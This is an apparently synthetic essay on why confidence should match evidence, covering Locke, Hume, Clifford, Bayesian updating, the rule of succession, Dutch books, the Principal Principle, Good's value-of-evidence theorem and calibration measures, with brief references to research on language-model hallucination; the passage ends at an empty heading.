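# Why a well-calibrated reasoner should admit ignorance: the Bayesian, calibration and scoring-rule arguments

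## Credence, evidence and the ways of admitting ignorance

Philosophers have argued for centuries that a person's confidence in a claim should match the evidence for it. Someone with little evidence on a question should therefore have little confidence in any particular answer, and should not talk as though they had more. Bayesian epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, expresses this principle in terms of probability. This makes it possible to work out how much confidence a body of evidence supports, and what a reasoner loses by being more confident than that.

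Suppose someone asks a passer-by for a stranger's birthday. Leaving out 29 February, there are 365 possible dates, and without evidence favoring any of them, each should have a probability of 1/365, or about 0.27%. Then a friend of the stranger mentions that the birthday is in September, October or November. Those months have 91 days, so the probability of each date in them rises to 1/91, or about 1.1%, and the probability of every other date drops to zero. A passer-by who answers "30 September" without qualification claims far more than the evidence supports in either situation, since even after the friend's remark the answer has a 90 in 91 chance of being wrong.

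Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* because the wrong answers are numerous and easy to count, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. They also asked a language model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A *credence* is an agent's degree of confidence in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum compares credence with the cruder attitudes of belief, disbelief and certainty. The birthday example shows why these attitudes aren't enough by themselves. It would be sensible for the passer-by to disbelieve that the stranger was born on 30 September, and just as sensible to disbelieve every other date, but then he would have rejected all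 of them while knowing that one is right. Philosophers call this puzzle the lottery paradox. Credences avoid it because he can give each of the 365 dates a credence of 1/365, and these add up to 1.

*Evidence* is information that bears on whether a claim is true. The friend's remark is evidence, but the ease with which "30 September" comes to mind is not, unless the passer-by has reason to think his hunches about birthdays tend to be right.

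An agent's credence before a piece of evidence arrives is its *prior*, and its credence afterwards is its *posterior*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an update in which the agent sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Here the friend's remark eliminates 274 dates. The remaining 91 had a total credence of 91/365, about a quarter, so the passer-by multiplies his credence in each by 365/91, roughly four, which raises it from 1/365 to 1/91. The common factor keeps these dates equally likely, because nothing in the remark favored, for example, 30 September over 1 October. The even spread at the start is a separate assumption, and Bayesians disagree about whether reason requires it. If the passer-by knew that births cluster in certain months,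 his prior should already reflect that.

*Expected value* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its credence. A ticket that pays $100 if the stranger was born on 30 September is worth $100 × 1/365, about 27 cents, to the passer-by with no evidence, and about $1.10 after the friend's remark. Someone with a credence of 0.9, as a confident answer suggests, should be willing to pay $90 for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this link between credences and prices as a rough one, because a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a cheap ticket on something she is nearly sure of. The ticket still shows well enough how large the gap is between a credence of 1/91 and a flat assertion.

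### Belief in proportion to evidence

The norm is older than Bayes's paper of 1763. John Locke stated it in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in a chapter on "enthusiasm", his word for the conviction of people who took their own strong feelings for messages from God. *Locke on Enthusiasm*, by Boespflug and Pasnau, dates the chapter to the book's fourth edition, in 1700. Locke says the sure mark of a lover of truth is that he holds no proposition with "greater assurance than the proofs it is built upon will warrant". He argues that unless a proposition is self-evident, all the evidence a person has for it lies in the proofs. Any assent beyond what they support, which Locke calls a "surplusage of assurance", must therefore come from something else, such as interest or passion, and neither has any bearing on whether the proposition is true. Locke adds that the enthusiast cannot offer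 the strength of his conviction as further proof, because people hold contradictory opinions with equal firmness, and if firmness were evidence, both sides would have it.

Locke thought of assent as a matter of degree, running from full assurance down through conjecture and doubt to distrust. In the chapter *Of Probability* he says a reasoner should examine the grounds on both sides and then assent "proportionably to the preponderancy of the greater grounds of probability". He gives the example of a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king, who had believed the ambassador's other stories, answered that now he was sure the man was lying. An English listener would have readily believed a report of people walking on ice because it agreed with everything he had seen of winters, whereas the king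 had only ever seen water as a liquid and had only the ambassador's word that it could harden.

The king was wrong about ice, but David Hume thought such doubt could be reasonable. In 1748 he discussed a similar case, in which an Indian prince refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly", given what he had experienced, and that it properly took very strong testimony to move him. Locke's king is harder to defend, because he went further than doubt and declared himself sure. The same discussion, in *Of Miracles*, contains Hume's famous sentence, "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence." In his example, a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other support only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred on one side and a single exception support a fairly strong one.

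Hume measured the exact force of the evidence by subtracting the smaller number of cases from the greater. Taken literally, this does not measure confidence. The difference is 50 both for 100 cases against 50 and for 1,000 against 950, but the favored side has two thirds of the cases in the first comparison and about 51% in the second. How confident one should be about the next case depends on the proportion, which is why the later theory uses probabilities.

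The mathematician W. K. Clifford turned the norm into a moral rule in *The Ethics of Belief*, an essay he first presented to the Metaphysical Society in 1876. Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, describes its thesis as a moralized form of evidentialism, the view that justified belief depends on evidence. Clifford's central case is a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, sincerely believing it is sound. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths, and just as guilty if the ship had come through safely, because the owner "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Case (2022), in *The Ethics of Belief*, takes "evidence" here to cover any experience or reasoning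 that counts for or against the truth of what is believed.

A passer-by who confidently named 30 September and happened to be right would be like the lucky shipowner. All three writers separate the quality of a belief from its success, and they seem plainly correct, since otherwise a lottery winner would count as an expert on lottery numbers. They differ on what the rule governs. Clifford's rule treats belief as something one either has or lacks. It forbids believing that the answer is 30 September both before and after the friend's remark, and doesn't take into account that the date has become four times as probable. Locke and Hume can account for that change, and the rest of the subject follows them.

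William James objected that Clifford had addressed only half of the matter. In a passage that the University of Notre Dame reproduces, James treats knowing the truth and avoiding error as separate commandments, and compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. The objection has force against a rule that recommends suspending belief whenever evidence falls short, because someone who never commits to anything never gets anything right. It is much weaker against graded confidence. The passer-by who gives each autumn date a probability of 1/91 has taken a position, and he has made full use of what the friend told him. Clifford allowed that people must often act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief, partly because acting is how they get more evidence.

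### Three ways of admitting ignorance

A person who accepts the norm and has little evidence can admit that lack of evidence in more than one way, and a listener learns something different from each.

He can state a probability close to the *base rate*, the share of cases in a class in which the event occurs. For example, he might say "There's about a 1 in 365 chance that it's 30 September." The listener then learns how much weight to put on the date, what a ticket on it is worth, and that the speaker probably knows nothing that sets this stranger apart from people in general. But the listener can't tell how much evidence the speaker has, since a demographer who has studied birth records for decades and a child who has only counted the days in a year may both say 1 in 365.

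A *set of probabilities* is meant to convey that missing part. Suppose the stranger comes from a country where births may be seasonal, and the passer-by has no idea how strongly or in which direction. Instead of giving one probability that the birthday falls in autumn, he might say that anything from 0.2 to 0.35 is compatible with what he knows. The width of the range shows the listener how little his evidence narrows down the answer. But the range doesn't give her a single price for a ticket that pays $100 if the birthday is in autumn, only that it is worth somewhere between $20 and $35. It is disputed whether a reasoner gains anything by holding such a range instead of a single credence.

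A reasoner can also *abstain* and say "I don't know." This is the most familiar way to admit ignorance and the least informative. The listener learns little more than that the speaker won't put forward an answer, because people abstain at very different levels of confidence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a date might offer it in a pub quiz but refuse to enter it on a passport application. A talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes that a model should abstain when its confidence falls below a target, which may change with the context. A listener who doesn't know the target can't tell whether "I don't know" reflects a credence of 1/365 or 0.6.

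Someone who doesn't know the exact date can give a vaguer answer instead of asserting one or staying silent. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". After the friend's remark, the passer-by can give the vaguer reply with full confidence, since his credences in the 91 dates add up to 1. He then asserts exactly what he has evidence for, which is often the most useful thing an ignorant person can do.

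An everyday hedge such as "I think" or "probably" helps a listener only to the extent that it distinguishes the speaker's right answers from the wrong ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that, in tests of language models, answers with an unprompted hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one were wrong 40.2% of the time, so a listener who trusted the unhedged answers would still have been misled about two times in five.

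### What to believe and what to say

The examples so far have not distinguished what credence an agent should have from what it should say, though these questions can have different answers.

Given a prior, the evidence determines what credence a reasoner should have, and the stakes don't affect it. The probability of 30 September doesn't change if the passer-by is offered a thousand dollars for the right date, or if he will lose his job for a wrong one. But what he should say does depend on the stakes, as well as on who is listening and what they will do with the answer.

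A person can proportion her credences to the evidence and still fail to admit ignorance. Suppose an exam question about the stranger's birthday earns one point for the right date and nothing for a wrong date or a blank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, gives the chance of guessing correctly as 1 in 365. The expected score for a guess is therefore 1/365 of a point, while a blank scores zero, so a student who wants points should write down a date. Her credences may fit the evidence perfectly, and she may know that she is almost certainly wrong, but a reader of her paper would see only a confident "30 September". What she writes doesn't match what she believes, and the marking scheme rewards the mismatch. Clifford's shipowner, by contrast, would have sincerely told anyone who asked that the ship was sound. His fault was in the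 belief itself, so changing the rewards for speaking honestly would not have corrected it.

Clifford considered the suggestion that the shipowner's only wrong was to let the ship sail, whatever he believed about it. He replied that a man already convinced of an answer cannot investigate the question as fairly as one who is still in doubt. This is plausible as a point about human psychology, and it gives a reason to care about credences even when nobody states them. It does not close the gap between the student's beliefs and her answers, because her beliefs are already in order. An examiner who wanted to learn them from her answers would have to change how answers are scored.

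Locke, Hume and Clifford left open how much confidence a given body of evidence warrants. They also left open what disadvantage, other than guilt or a deficient love of truth, comes from having more confidence than that. Three arguments address these questions. The Bayesian argument concerns an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability and which starts with its confidence spread over many possibilities. Such an agent can come to favor one possibility strongly only through evidence that counts against the others. The calibration argument compares stated probabilities with results. If an agent guesses a long run of birthdays and claims 90% confidence in each guess, but gets only about one in 365 right, its results show that its confidence was far too high. The scoring argument concerns which probabilities to report. Under certain formulas for grading probabilities, called strictly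 proper scoring rules, an agent can expect its best score only by reporting its actual credence.

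## How Bayesian reasoning limits confidence to the evidence

In the birthday example the friend's remark flatly contradicts 274 dates, so the passer-by can simply strike them out. Most evidence is less decisive. A witness may be mistaken, and a medical test sometimes comes out positive in a healthy patient. Such evidence is compatible both with a claim and with its denial, and is only more probable under one than under the other. Bayes' theorem covers these cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E equals the credence in E supposing H is true, times the prior credence in H, divided by the prior credence in E. Writing the same equation for not-H and dividing the two gets rid of the credence in E and leaves the *odds form*:

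odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H) / P(E if not H)

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, so a credence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

After the friend's remark, the passer-by's credence of 1/91 in 30 September means odds of 1 to 90. Suppose he then asks whether that is the date, and the friend nods. If the friend nods at whatever people propose, he would have nodded at a wrong date too, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 90. If he nods at the right date nine times in ten and at a wrong one three times in ten, the ratio is 3, the odds rise to 1 to 30, and the credence rises to about 3%. A credence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. To get there from 1 to 90, the passer-by needs evidence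 that is 810 times as probable if the date is right as if it is wrong, which the stranger's passport might provide.

An agent that updates this way does not become more confident by reconsidering the same evidence, since a train of thought that would have run the same way whether or not the claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1. But thinking does sometimes justify more confidence. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. Bayesians usually reply that he learned a logical fact, but the laws of probability seem to require that an agent already be certain of all such facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several further difficulties with the reply. The limit on confidence is therefore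 clearest for evidence from outside the agent's own reasoning.

### Learning an unknown chance

Sometimes the thing to learn is itself a probability, such as the chance that a coin lands heads or that a treatment works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who spreads her credence uniformly over the possible values of such a chance. She gives a credence of 0.1 to the claim that it lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the same to every other interval of that length. If the chance of success is x, the probability of a particular run of n trials with s successes is x^s × (1 − x)^(n − s). She multiplies her uniform prior by this expression and rescales the result so that it again adds up to 1. The mean of the new distribution is also her credence that the next trial will succeed:

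(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. The agent reasons as if she had seen one success and one failure before the trials began.

After 3 successes in 4 trials, her credence in another success is 4/6, or 0.667. After 300 successes in 400 trials, it is 301/402, or 0.749. The success rate is 75% in both samples, but the small one leaves her closer to her starting credence of 0.5. It also leaves her much less sure what the chance is. After 4 trials, 95% of her credence lies between about 0.28 and 0.95, and after 400 it lies between about 0.71 and 0.79. One more failure would lower the first credence to 0.571 and the second to 0.747.

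High confidence takes a lot of evidence under this rule. She needs 18 successes and no failures to reach 0.95, and 98 to reach 0.99. These figures depend on the prior, and whether a uniform prior correctly represents having no evidence is a separate dispute. Someone who started as if she had already seen 50 successes and 50 failures would have a confidence of 0.51 after 3 successes in 4 trials, and 0.70 after 300 in 400. The two agents differ by 0.16 after the small sample and by 0.05 after the large one.

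### What an agent can expect to learn

Before an agent receives evidence, her expected posterior credence in a hypothesis H equals her prior credence. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) gives a short derivation. The expected posterior is the sum, over all possible observations, of the credence she would have in H after each observation multiplied by the probability of making it. Each product is the probability that H is true and that she makes that observation. Together the observations cover every case, so the products add up to the probability of H, which is her prior credence.

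The agent who has seen 3 successes in 4 trials has a credence of 2/3 that the next will succeed. If it does, her credence in another success rises to 5/7, and if it fails, her credence drops to 4/7. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, is again 2/3. She knows that her credence will change, but she cannot expect it to rise on average.

The same arithmetic limits how often she can expect to become confident. Suppose her credence in a claim is 0.1 and an investigation might raise it to 0.9. The probability that this happens is at most 1 in 9. If it were higher, the average of her possible later credences would exceed 0.1, even if every other outcome lowered her credence to zero. Someone who predicts that a weekend's reading will make them surer of their opinion therefore either already has grounds to be surer or plans to count only the favorable passages.

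The result assumes that the agent expects to update by Bayes' theorem and to remember what she has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, adapted from Talbott, in which a woman knows she is eating spaghetti but is confident that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate. She can foresee that her credence that she ate spaghetti will drop, but there is nothing wrong with her present credence.

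### The betting argument and the coherent dogmatist

All of this assumes that credences should obey the laws of probability. The best-known argument that they should comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and it treats credences as fair prices for bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. He considers $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 a fair price for one that pays $100 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells him both collects $105 and pays out on exactly one, so the agent loses $5 whatever happens. If his credences added up to only 0.90, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from him for $90 and collect $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti used "coherent" for credences that no Dutch book can exploit,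 and these are provably the ones that obey the probability axioms. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits the philosopher David Lewis with a related argument for Bayesian updating.

One complaint is that losing money is a practical misfortune, not an error about the truth. Some Bayesians therefore argue from accuracy instead. They show that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth however things turn out. Both arguments support coherence, which is a weaker demand than it may seem.

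Suppose a dogmatist has no evidence about a claim but gives it a credence of 0.999, and gives its denial 0.001. He pays $99.90 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and 10 cents for one worth $100 if it is false. Together the tickets cost him $100 and return $100 either way, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from him. He also updates correctly. If three independent pieces of evidence arrive, each ten times more probable if the claim is false, his odds fall from 999 to 1 to 999 to 1,000, and his credence falls to about 0.5. Someone who started at 0.5 would now have a credence of about 0.001. Both have followed every rule so far, and a dogmatist who started with a credence even closer to 1 could have seen the same evidence and barely changed his mind.

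Subjective Bayesians, who hold that any coherent prior is permissible, reply to such cases with theorems on the merging of opinions. These show that, under certain conditions, two coherent agents must be certain that their credences will converge as shared evidence accumulates without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the usual worry that convergence may take too long. Evidence can never correct some priors. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, rules out a prior of zero for anything possible, because someone who started there would refuse to believe it "no matter what the evidence in [its] favor." This excludes an agent who starts out certain, but still allows one who starts at 0.999.

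### Norms that tie credence to chance

The betting argument therefore explains why confidence should change with the evidence, but not where it should start. To address this, philosophers have added norms that tie credences to *chances*, the objective probabilities of events such as a coin toss or the decay of an atom.

Lewis introduces his norm with a questionnaire. If you are sure that a coin due to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of heads, how strongly should you believe that it will land heads? The answer is 50%. He then adds that the coin's weight is off center, that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that duplicates land heads about 90% of the time, but supposes you are still sure that today's chance is 50%. Your credence in heads should still be 50%, because the new facts bear on the outcome only through the chance. Lewis calls such evidence *admissible*. A report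 from a fairly reliable witness who saw the coin land heads is not admissible, because it bears on the outcome directly, and anyone who hears it should have a credence in heads close to 1.

The general rule is Lewis's *Principal Principle*. Let C be any reasonable initial credences, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. Then

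C(A given X and E) = x

When someone is unsure of the chance, the principle sets her credence to the average of the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50%, 0.22 that it is 35%, and 0.51 that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, which is 0.62. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* reports that Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant, but the basic idea remains widely used.

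If the dogmatist is 99.9% confident of heads and admits that the chance is 50%, he violates the principle. But if he is just as dogmatic about the chance, he doesn't violate it. Lewis's second question involves someone who remains convinced that the chance of heads is 50% after seeing 86 heads in 100 tosses. Lewis grants that this may be unreasonable but says it doesn't matter for his purpose. He compares his rule to a moral code on which robbery is wrong, but anyone who robs anyway should rob only the rich.

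Williamson (2019), in *Calibration for Epistemic Causality*, starts instead from what the evidence establishes about chances. Under his norm, Chance Calibration, if an agent's evidence establishes that the true chances lie within some set, her credences must lie within that set or among the weighted averages of its members. Suppose long testing has established that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.85 and 0.90. The norm then rules out a credence in heads of 0.5 or 0.999, whatever the agent thinks the chance is. Williamson counts it as an advantage that his norm applies even to an agent with no opinions about chances, whom the Principal Principle doesn't constrain. By calibration he means agreement with chances, whereas forecasters judge calibration by comparing stated probabilities with what happened.

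Williamson adds a norm of *equivocation*. As he summarizes it in *Objective Bayesianism*, an agent should adopt credences near 0 or 1 only where the other norms force her to. *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism* (Wallmann and Williamson, 2020) gives an example that uses both norms. The chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and there is no evidence about some unrelated claim B, so the credence in "rain or B" must be from 0.7 to 1. Equivocation splits the 0.3 for "no rain" equally between B and not-B, which gives a credence of 0.85 in "rain or B".

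The dogmatist violates calibration if the evidence restricts the chance, and equivocation if there is no evidence. The weak point is the word "establishes," because no finite run of tosses logically implies a chance between 0.85 and 0.90, so someone must decide when the data are good enough. Williamson says that this inference depends partly on what an agent is disposed to infer, and that she may be more cautious when an error would have serious consequences. Some personal judgment therefore remains in deciding what the data establish, before the norms are applied.

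### The subjectivist's objection

Subjectivists have long doubted that rules can replace personal judgment. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), Good objects that instructions meant to do so are either imprecise or precise only in ideal circumstances, and that they sometimes contradict one's convictions. He would rather give judgment a recognized place from the start. De Finetti argued that the Principal Principle is unnecessary. If an agent thinks the order of successes and failures makes no difference, his credences already behave as if he were uncertain about an unknown chance, so he can do statistics without believing in chances. A broader objection is that nobody is obliged to accept such norms, since they merely express a stance that some people choose to take.

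Williamson (2011) answers this last charge by arguing that the norms are part of the concept of a degree of belief. This is persuasive for the link with chances. If someone claims to be certain that a coin has a 50% chance of heads and then pays $99.90 for a $100 ticket on heads, it is hard to see what his certainty about the chance amounts to. Subjectivists who rely on the betting argument have a particular reason to accept the link, because there is also a betting argument for the Principal Principle. The ticket buyer isn't sure to lose on a single toss, but the ticket is worth $50 by the chance he accepts, so he can expect to lose $49.90 each time he buys one. The reply is much less persuasive for equivocation. Someone who has no evidence about B and gives it a credence of 0.3 may be arbitrary, but she doesn't seem to have misunderstood what a credence is.

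Wallmann and Williamson argue that subjective Bayesianism cannot properly accommodate the Principal Principle. Suppose an agent knows that the chance of rain is 0.7 and, on much weaker grounds, has a credence of 0.3 that a man named Fred will have a recurrence of cancer. She has no evidence of any connection between the two. Then she learns that either both are true or both are false. Before she learned this, each of those possibilities had a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so her credence in rain must now be 0.5. Wallmann and Williamson find this unacceptable, because a known chance ought to count for more than a poorly supported opinion. A subjectivist could accept the 0.5 and say that an agent who didn't trust her 0.3 shouldn't have adopted it. That answer works only if people choose their priors more carefully than subjectivism requires.

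### The value of free evidence

Neither coherence nor a link to chances requires an agent to look for evidence. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson raised this problem in 1931 with the example of a playing card lying face down. Someone drew it from a full pack, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. We then notice a mark on its back, and only 1 in 5 marked cards is a jack, queen or king. Each probability is correct relative to the information it is based on, so we still need a reason to prefer the one based on more information.

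*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces answers to the question of why a reasoner should gather evidence, from Hosiasson through an unpublished note by Ramsey and Leonard Savage's 1954 book to a three-page paper by I. J. Good (1967). Good proved that a coherent agent who can make a free observation before choosing always expects to do at least as well by making it. Without the observation, she must pick one act and take its average payoff over all the results she might have seen, whereas with it she can pick the best act for each result. She can still pick the same act every time, so she cannot expect to do worse. The expected gain is zero only if one act is best whatever she observes. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that is itself uncertain.

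Suppose Clifford's shipowner has a credence of 0.6 that his ship is sound. Sending it out has a value of +1 if it is sound and −1 if it isn't, and keeping it in port has a value of 0. If he sends it out without a survey, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If a free survey would establish for certain whether the ship is sound, he can send it out only if it is, which raises the expected value to 0.6. The survey is therefore worth 0.4 to him.

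| Credence that the ship is sound | Best choice without a survey | Expected payoff without a survey | Expected payoff with a free survey | Worth of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stay in port | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | Sail | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | Sail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | Sail | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) explains why the last column is never negative. Information can move an agent's credence to any of several posteriors, whose average, weighted by probability, is the prior. Here the survey moves a credence of 0.6 either to 1, with probability 0.6, or to 0, with probability 0.4. The best available payoff is zero for credences up to 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Because this curve bends upward, the average payoff at the posteriors is never below the payoff at the prior.

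Now suppose the survey costs 0.1. At a credence of 0.6 it is still well worth buying, and leaves an expected payoff of 0.5. But if the evidence warrants a credence of 0.6 and the owner has convinced himself that it is 0.95, he values the survey at only 0.05, declines it and sends the ship out. His expected payoff, calculated from the warranted credence, is then 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the evidence warranted only 0.3, his expected payoff would be −0.4 instead of 0.2.

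Too little confidence does less harm than too much in this example. If an owner's evidence warrants 0.95 but he holds 0.6, he buys a survey he didn't need, which lowers his expected payoff on that evidence from 0.9 to 0.85. Asking needlessly loses at most the price of the answer, while failing to ask can lead to the whole loss the answer would have prevented. If the survey were more expensive, or the ship had to leave at once, too little confidence could do more harm than too much.

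The theorem also requires that the agent's choice not change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about, one of the conditions listed in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). This condition can fail in games, for example when an opponent anticipates her choice, and extra information can then leave a player worse off.

A more serious difficulty in using Good's theorem against overconfidence is that it ranks choices by the agent's own credences. For an owner who really holds 0.95, declining the survey is therefore the right decision. He can't tell from his own calculation that 0.95 is too high, and would have to check how often ships turned out to be sound when he was that confident in them.

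## What calibration means and what it leaves out

Suppose the shipowner looks back over all the ships to which he gave a credence of 0.95. If 19 in 20 were sound, the figure has held up. If only 12 in 20 were, he has been overconfident, however careful each judgment felt. Forecasters call the property he is looking for *calibration*. An agent is calibrated if, for every probability p that it uses,

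P(event occurs | stated probability is p) = p

where the bar means "given that". In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the example of a forecaster who says 30% on many days. He is well calibrated at that value if it rains on 30% of those days in the long run.

Calibration is defined for a record of forecasts, not a single one. If someone gives a 25% chance of rain and it rains, nobody can tell from that day alone whether he was wrong. Calibration also doesn't determine one correct probability for each day. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that one calibrated forecaster may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain while another gives it 30%. They group the days differently, so tomorrow falls among mostly rainy days in one record and mostly dry days in the other. Dawid thought it an advantage that the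 test doesn't use a "true" probability of rain on a given day, because he doubted that anyone could say what that was.

### Weaker and stronger versions

The weakest calibration requirement is that forecasts match results on average. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.9 chance of rain on 100 days and a 0.1 chance on another 100, and it rains on 50 days in each group. His average forecast is 0.5 and it rained on half the days, so he meets the requirement, even though every forecast was 0.4 away from the frequency of rain in its group.

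A stricter version requires the average forecast to match the frequency of rain among forecasts above some threshold, such as 0.5. That forecaster fails because his high forecasts averaged 0.9, but it rained on only 50% of those days. Another forecaster says 0.6 on 50 days, of which 40 are rainy, and 0.8 on 50 others, of which 30 are rainy. He passes because his forecasts average 0.7 and it rained on 70 of the 100 days. His forecasts are good enough for a farmer who wants to cover his hay whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.5. They would mislead a farmer who wants to cover his hay only when the chance exceeds 0.7, since he would cover it on the drier days and leave it out on the wetter ones.

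Dawid's definition requires a match at every value, which is the same as requiring one at every threshold. The days with a forecast of exactly 0.6 are the days at 0.6 or more, minus the days above 0.6, so if both of those sets match, the days at exactly 0.6 must match too.

A forecaster can pass even this test and still be badly wrong about a recognizable kind of day. Suppose he says 0.7 on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them. If 50 of the days were in September and 45 of those were rainy, he should have said 0.9 in September and 0.5 the rest of the time. Gopalan and Hu give a more serious example, a model of disease risk that is calibrated for patients in general but not for the few with a certain medical history. *Multicalibration* requires forecasts to match observed frequencies within each of a chosen collection of groups as well as overall. The available data and computing power limit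 how many groups can be included.

Dawid's own tests go further by letting a critic choose which days to check, using any rule that relies only on information available before the outcome. Consider a forecaster who uses the rule of succession in a town where it rains on 30% of days. His forecasts settle near 0.3 and pass the ordinary test. But if rain comes in spells, a critic who checks only the days that follow a rainy day may find rain on 60% of them. To pass that check, the forecaster would have to take the previous day's weather into account.

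### Measuring the error

A *reliability diagram* plots stated probabilities along the bottom and the share of events that occurred up the side. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that events occurred less often than the agent predicted. *Expected calibration error* summarizes the diagram as the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by each point's share of the forecasts.

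Suppose a person answers 200 questions. She gives 100 of her answers a probability of 0.9, and 70 of them are right. She gives the other 100 a probability of 0.6, and 60 are right. Her expected calibration error is

½ × |0.70 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

She can fix this by saying 0.7 where she used to say 0.9. Her calibration error on these questions then falls to zero, although she still gets the same 130 answers right. She has learned how often she is right when she feels that sure, but nothing about the subject.

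She doesn't have to wait for the end of the test to do this. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) analyze a procedure that replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. They prove that in the long run the procedure removes the part of the Brier score due to miscalibration, even if the frequencies never converge.

These calculations are easy because the person uses only two values. Someone who gives forecasts like 0.62 and 0.6837 may never repeat one, so analysts usually group nearby forecasts into bins. Errors inside a bin can cancel. If 39 of 50 answers given at 0.62 are right and 31 of 50 given at 0.78 are right, a single bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has an average forecast of 0.70 and a share correct of 0.70. The measured error is zero, even though each forecast is 0.16 away from the share correct in its own group.

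Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each holds few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of ten answers, she will get exactly nine right only about 39% of the time. Her measured error will average about 0.07, compared with less than 0.01 for a thousand such answers. Her true error is zero and measured error can't be negative, so chance can only make her look worse calibrated than she is.

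A perfectly calibrated predictor can appear badly calibrated if its forecasts aren't grouped into bins. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and no two are the same. Without bins, each forecast is compared with a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1 and so at least 1/3 away. The measured error is about 0.48, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. For T forecasts, the best compromise is to use about as many equal bins as the cube root of T, or 10 bins for 1,000 forecasts and 100 for a million.

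Expected calibration error can also jump when forecasts barely change. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a forecaster always says 0.5, so his error is zero. If he starts saying 0.501 on the days when it will rain and 0.499 on the days when it won't, his error rises to 0.499, even though his forecasts now show exactly which days will be wet. Gopalan and Hu describe several newer measures that avoid such jumps, but report that none has yet met every reasonable requirement.

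No choice of measure helps if the questions depend on each other. Seidenfeld (1985) argues in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that surveys that ignore the connections between their questions are useless for correcting anyone's probabilities. If a quiz contains 50 questions about the populations of European cities, a person who thinks European cities are larger than they are will get many of them wrong for the same reason. Her 50 answers are weaker evidence of how she would do on other topics than 50 unrelated answers would be.

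### What calibration is worth to someone who acts on it

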